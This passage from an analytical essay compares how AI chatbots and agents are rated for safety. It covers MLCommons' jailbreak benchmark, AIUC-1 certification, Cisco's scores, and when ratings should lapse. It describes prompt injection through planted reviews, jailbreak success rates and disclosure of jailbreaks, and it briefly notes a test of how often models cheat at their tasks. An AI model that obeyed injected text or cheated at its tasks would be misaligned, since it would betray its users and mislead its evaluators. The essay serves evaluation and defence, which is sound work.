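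A model earns the top grade, "Excellent", if it gives forbidden answers no more than 0.1% of the time. The other grades compare its rate with that of a reference model. "Very Good" means at most half the reference's rate, "Good" means between half and one and a half times that rate, "Fair" extends to three times, and "Poor" is anything worse. A weak model can therefore be rated "Good" if the reference is also weak. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the previous graded release, a model rated "Good" could give forbidden answers between 7.7% and 23.1% of the time. None of the 39 systems in that release was rated above "Good" for jailbreak resistance.

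The "Excellent" threshold is stricter than the test can support. Even if a model gave no forbidden answers to 264 independent requests, the upper bound on its true rate of such answers would be about 1.1%, or 11 times the threshold. Rewriting each request in several ways adds attempts without adding new requests.

The automated judge is a larger problem. When MLCommons described version 0.5, it promised lower error rates for version 1.0. The share of forbidden answers that the judge missed fell slightly, from 17.1% to 16.4%, but the share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged rose from 29.7% to 37.9%. These figures come from a sample of 859 answers that people had checked, and they can't apply to the whole benchmark. If they did, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of answers even from a perfectly safe model, but the overall share of answers flagged under attack was only 18.65%. The sample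 was presumably harder to judge than the full set, so readers can't use its error rates to correct the published results.

Three models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, appeared safer under attack than without it. They may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or produced answers that the judge couldn't decode. Maple and colleagues say they can't yet tell which. They plan to use a better judge and more human checking in version 1.1, and are withholding each model's results by category until they can publish margins of error.

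The group includes employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Google made two of the eight models. A fixed selection rule based mainly on download counts reduced the scope for favouritism. According to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons also offered sponsors a place in the public results for the original launch of its separate safety benchmark.

For the furniture shop, the most important omission is prompt injection. A model graded "Excellent" might still obey a stranger's review.

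#### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the shop needs, because it covers agents with tools. According to a consultancy's listing, AWS Marketplace's *axigetik*, it has 51 requirements in areas including security, privacy, safety and reliability. Auditors examine the company's controls and test the agent before certification, then repeat the audit every year and run technical tests at least quarterly. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also describes a combination of adversarial testing and audit.

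Schellman was the first authorised auditor, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. Sensiba says AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so two certificates issued six months apart may be based on different requirements. The Cloud Security Alliance now recognises certified organisations in its STAR registry, alongside the older certificates on vendors' controls.

Fieldguide (2026) announced in May that Schellman had certified its Field Agents, which help accounting firms with audits. The company says that the certificate "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in demanding work. That claim goes too far, because a pass shows only that an auditor judged the requirements met. A buyer needs the underlying report to learn which version and tools the auditor tested, how hard the testers tried and how often they succeeded.

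AIUC wrote the standard, authorises the auditors and sells insurance. Critics see a conflict of interest and compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would cost them money, since they would have to pay for losses caused by certified agents. This argument is somewhat convincing for the agents AIUC insures, but much less so for those it only certifies.

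#### Cisco

Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explain that Cisco's score averages a model's resistance to single prompts and its resistance in longer conversations. A score of 85% or more counts as "Excellent", 70% to 84% as "Good", 50% to 69% as "Fair" and anything lower as "Poor". Up to 15% of attacks can therefore succeed against an "Excellent" model, compared with 0.1% at MLCommons. The tests differ, but a buyer who sees only the word "Excellent" cannot tell how far apart the thresholds are.

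The formula gives GPT-5.4 a score of 86%, or "Excellent", and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite 79%, or "Good", when applied to the rates that Conley and Chang published in May. In conversations, however, attacks succeeded about three times as often against GPT-5.4 as against Nova 2 Lite. A company whose customers have long chats with its assistant might reasonably prefer Nova 2 Lite despite its lower grade.

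Cisco pays for the leaderboard and also uses the findings for its own security product, AI Defense (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Cisco says it does not guarantee that a model is "safe, secure, or fit for your specific use case".

### One grade or a profile

Some evaluators want a single grade that any buyer can use. Others think the only honest rating is a profile with separate results for each attack surface and kind of attacker.

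Peter Mattson of MLCommons wants grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with", as quoted in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). A furniture shop owner who has perhaps half an hour to choose a chatbot and doesn't know what a connector is can use such a grade. A customer can also write one into a contract by requiring at least "Good". Perhaps the best argument for a grade is that a profile of separate scores gives a salesperson more numbers to choose from, as Anthropic's card for Opus 5 did. Hearing only the most flattering number leaves a buyer worse off than hearing an average.

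The argument for a profile is that products rank differently depending on the attack, as the models that Conley and Chang tested did. For eight of the 15 models, the attack success rates for single prompts and conversations differed by more than 15 percentage points, a gap at which they recommend that a person review the results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a newer scheme from Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks. On prompt injection, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with an attack success rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on a different test, which measures how often a model cheats at its task. Gray Swan says that it funds these evaluations itself, and although it has a partnership with Nvidia on new benchmarks, Nvidia's model still ranked last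 on prompt injection.

Three studies could settle much of this dispute. The first would test the same 30 or so finished products on every surface with equally strong attackers. If products that resist attacks on one surface nearly always resist them on the others, a single grade loses little information. The second would give some buyers a grade and others a profile, ask both groups to choose a product for a described use, and compare how often attacks on the chosen products succeed. The third would follow rated products for a year to see whether grades or profiles better predict actual incidents.

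The results so far favour profiles on the first point, though most of them concern models, not finished products. How well buyers would understand a profile is a separate question, and a profile helps only if they read it. Labels like UL's could offer a compromise, since "TL-30x6" is short but still specifies the tools, the time and the surfaces. An office assistant's rating could similarly read "Email: D, outsider, 50 tries". The company that wants email summaries could look up that line and ignore the rest.

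### Expiry and withdrawal

Every rating needs an end date, because attackers keep learning even when a product stays the same. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard built on 1,000 handwritten prompts, is now labeled "Deprecated (as of January 2025)". A badge copied onto a vendor's website has no such label, so it should link to a register where the rating body shows whether the rating is still valid.

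Some changes should end a rating early. For its benchmarks, MLCommons treats a system as a different one after any change that affects how it works from end to end. That is the safest rule, but a vendor that adjusts its filters every week would never hold a valid rating. A more practical scheme could treat events differently:

| Event | Effect on the rating | What restores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
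| The vendor replaces the model | It lapses on the day of the change | A full new test |
| The chatbot gets a new tool or wider permissions | It lapses for every surface from which an attacker could reach the tool | Tests of those surfaces with the tool switched on |
| The vendor changes a filter or the instructions | It continues for a short, fixed time | A repeat of a sample of the original attacks, and some new ones |
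| Somebody publishes a working attack | The register shows a warning, and the rating is suspended if the rating body can reproduce the attack | A repair that also stops variations of the attack |
| The end date passes | It lapses | A full new test |

Nobody can apply these rules unless the rating states exactly what the testers examined. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators specify the configuration and report uncertainty and limitations. Retesting at fixed intervals isn't enough, because under a quarterly schedule a vendor could replace its model the day after a test and keep its certificate for almost three months before anyone tested the new version.

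The rule for new tools makes sense because a planted review can do far more harm once the chatbot can send emails, even if it reads the same reviews as before and the attack success rate has not changed.

A published attack matters even if the rating allowed for some failures. Suppose testers tried 1,000 different attacks on ShopHelper and one worked. The 0.1% success rate was a reasonable estimate while attackers had to find that attack themselves, but once it is published, most of them will start with it. The rating body should still reproduce the attack before suspending the rating, or a competitor could get a rival's rating suspended with a false report. After the vendor fixes the problem, the rating body should test new variations, since the fix may block only the published wording.

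Many working attacks never become public. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Their bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements. Gleave adds that developers decide for themselves how quickly to update their safeguards and don't guarantee to act on a report. A product could therefore keep its rating for months while its vendor knows of an attack that defeats it. A rating body could prevent this by requiring vendors to pass on every credible report of a working attack within a few days, and by withdrawing the rating of any vendor that doesn't.
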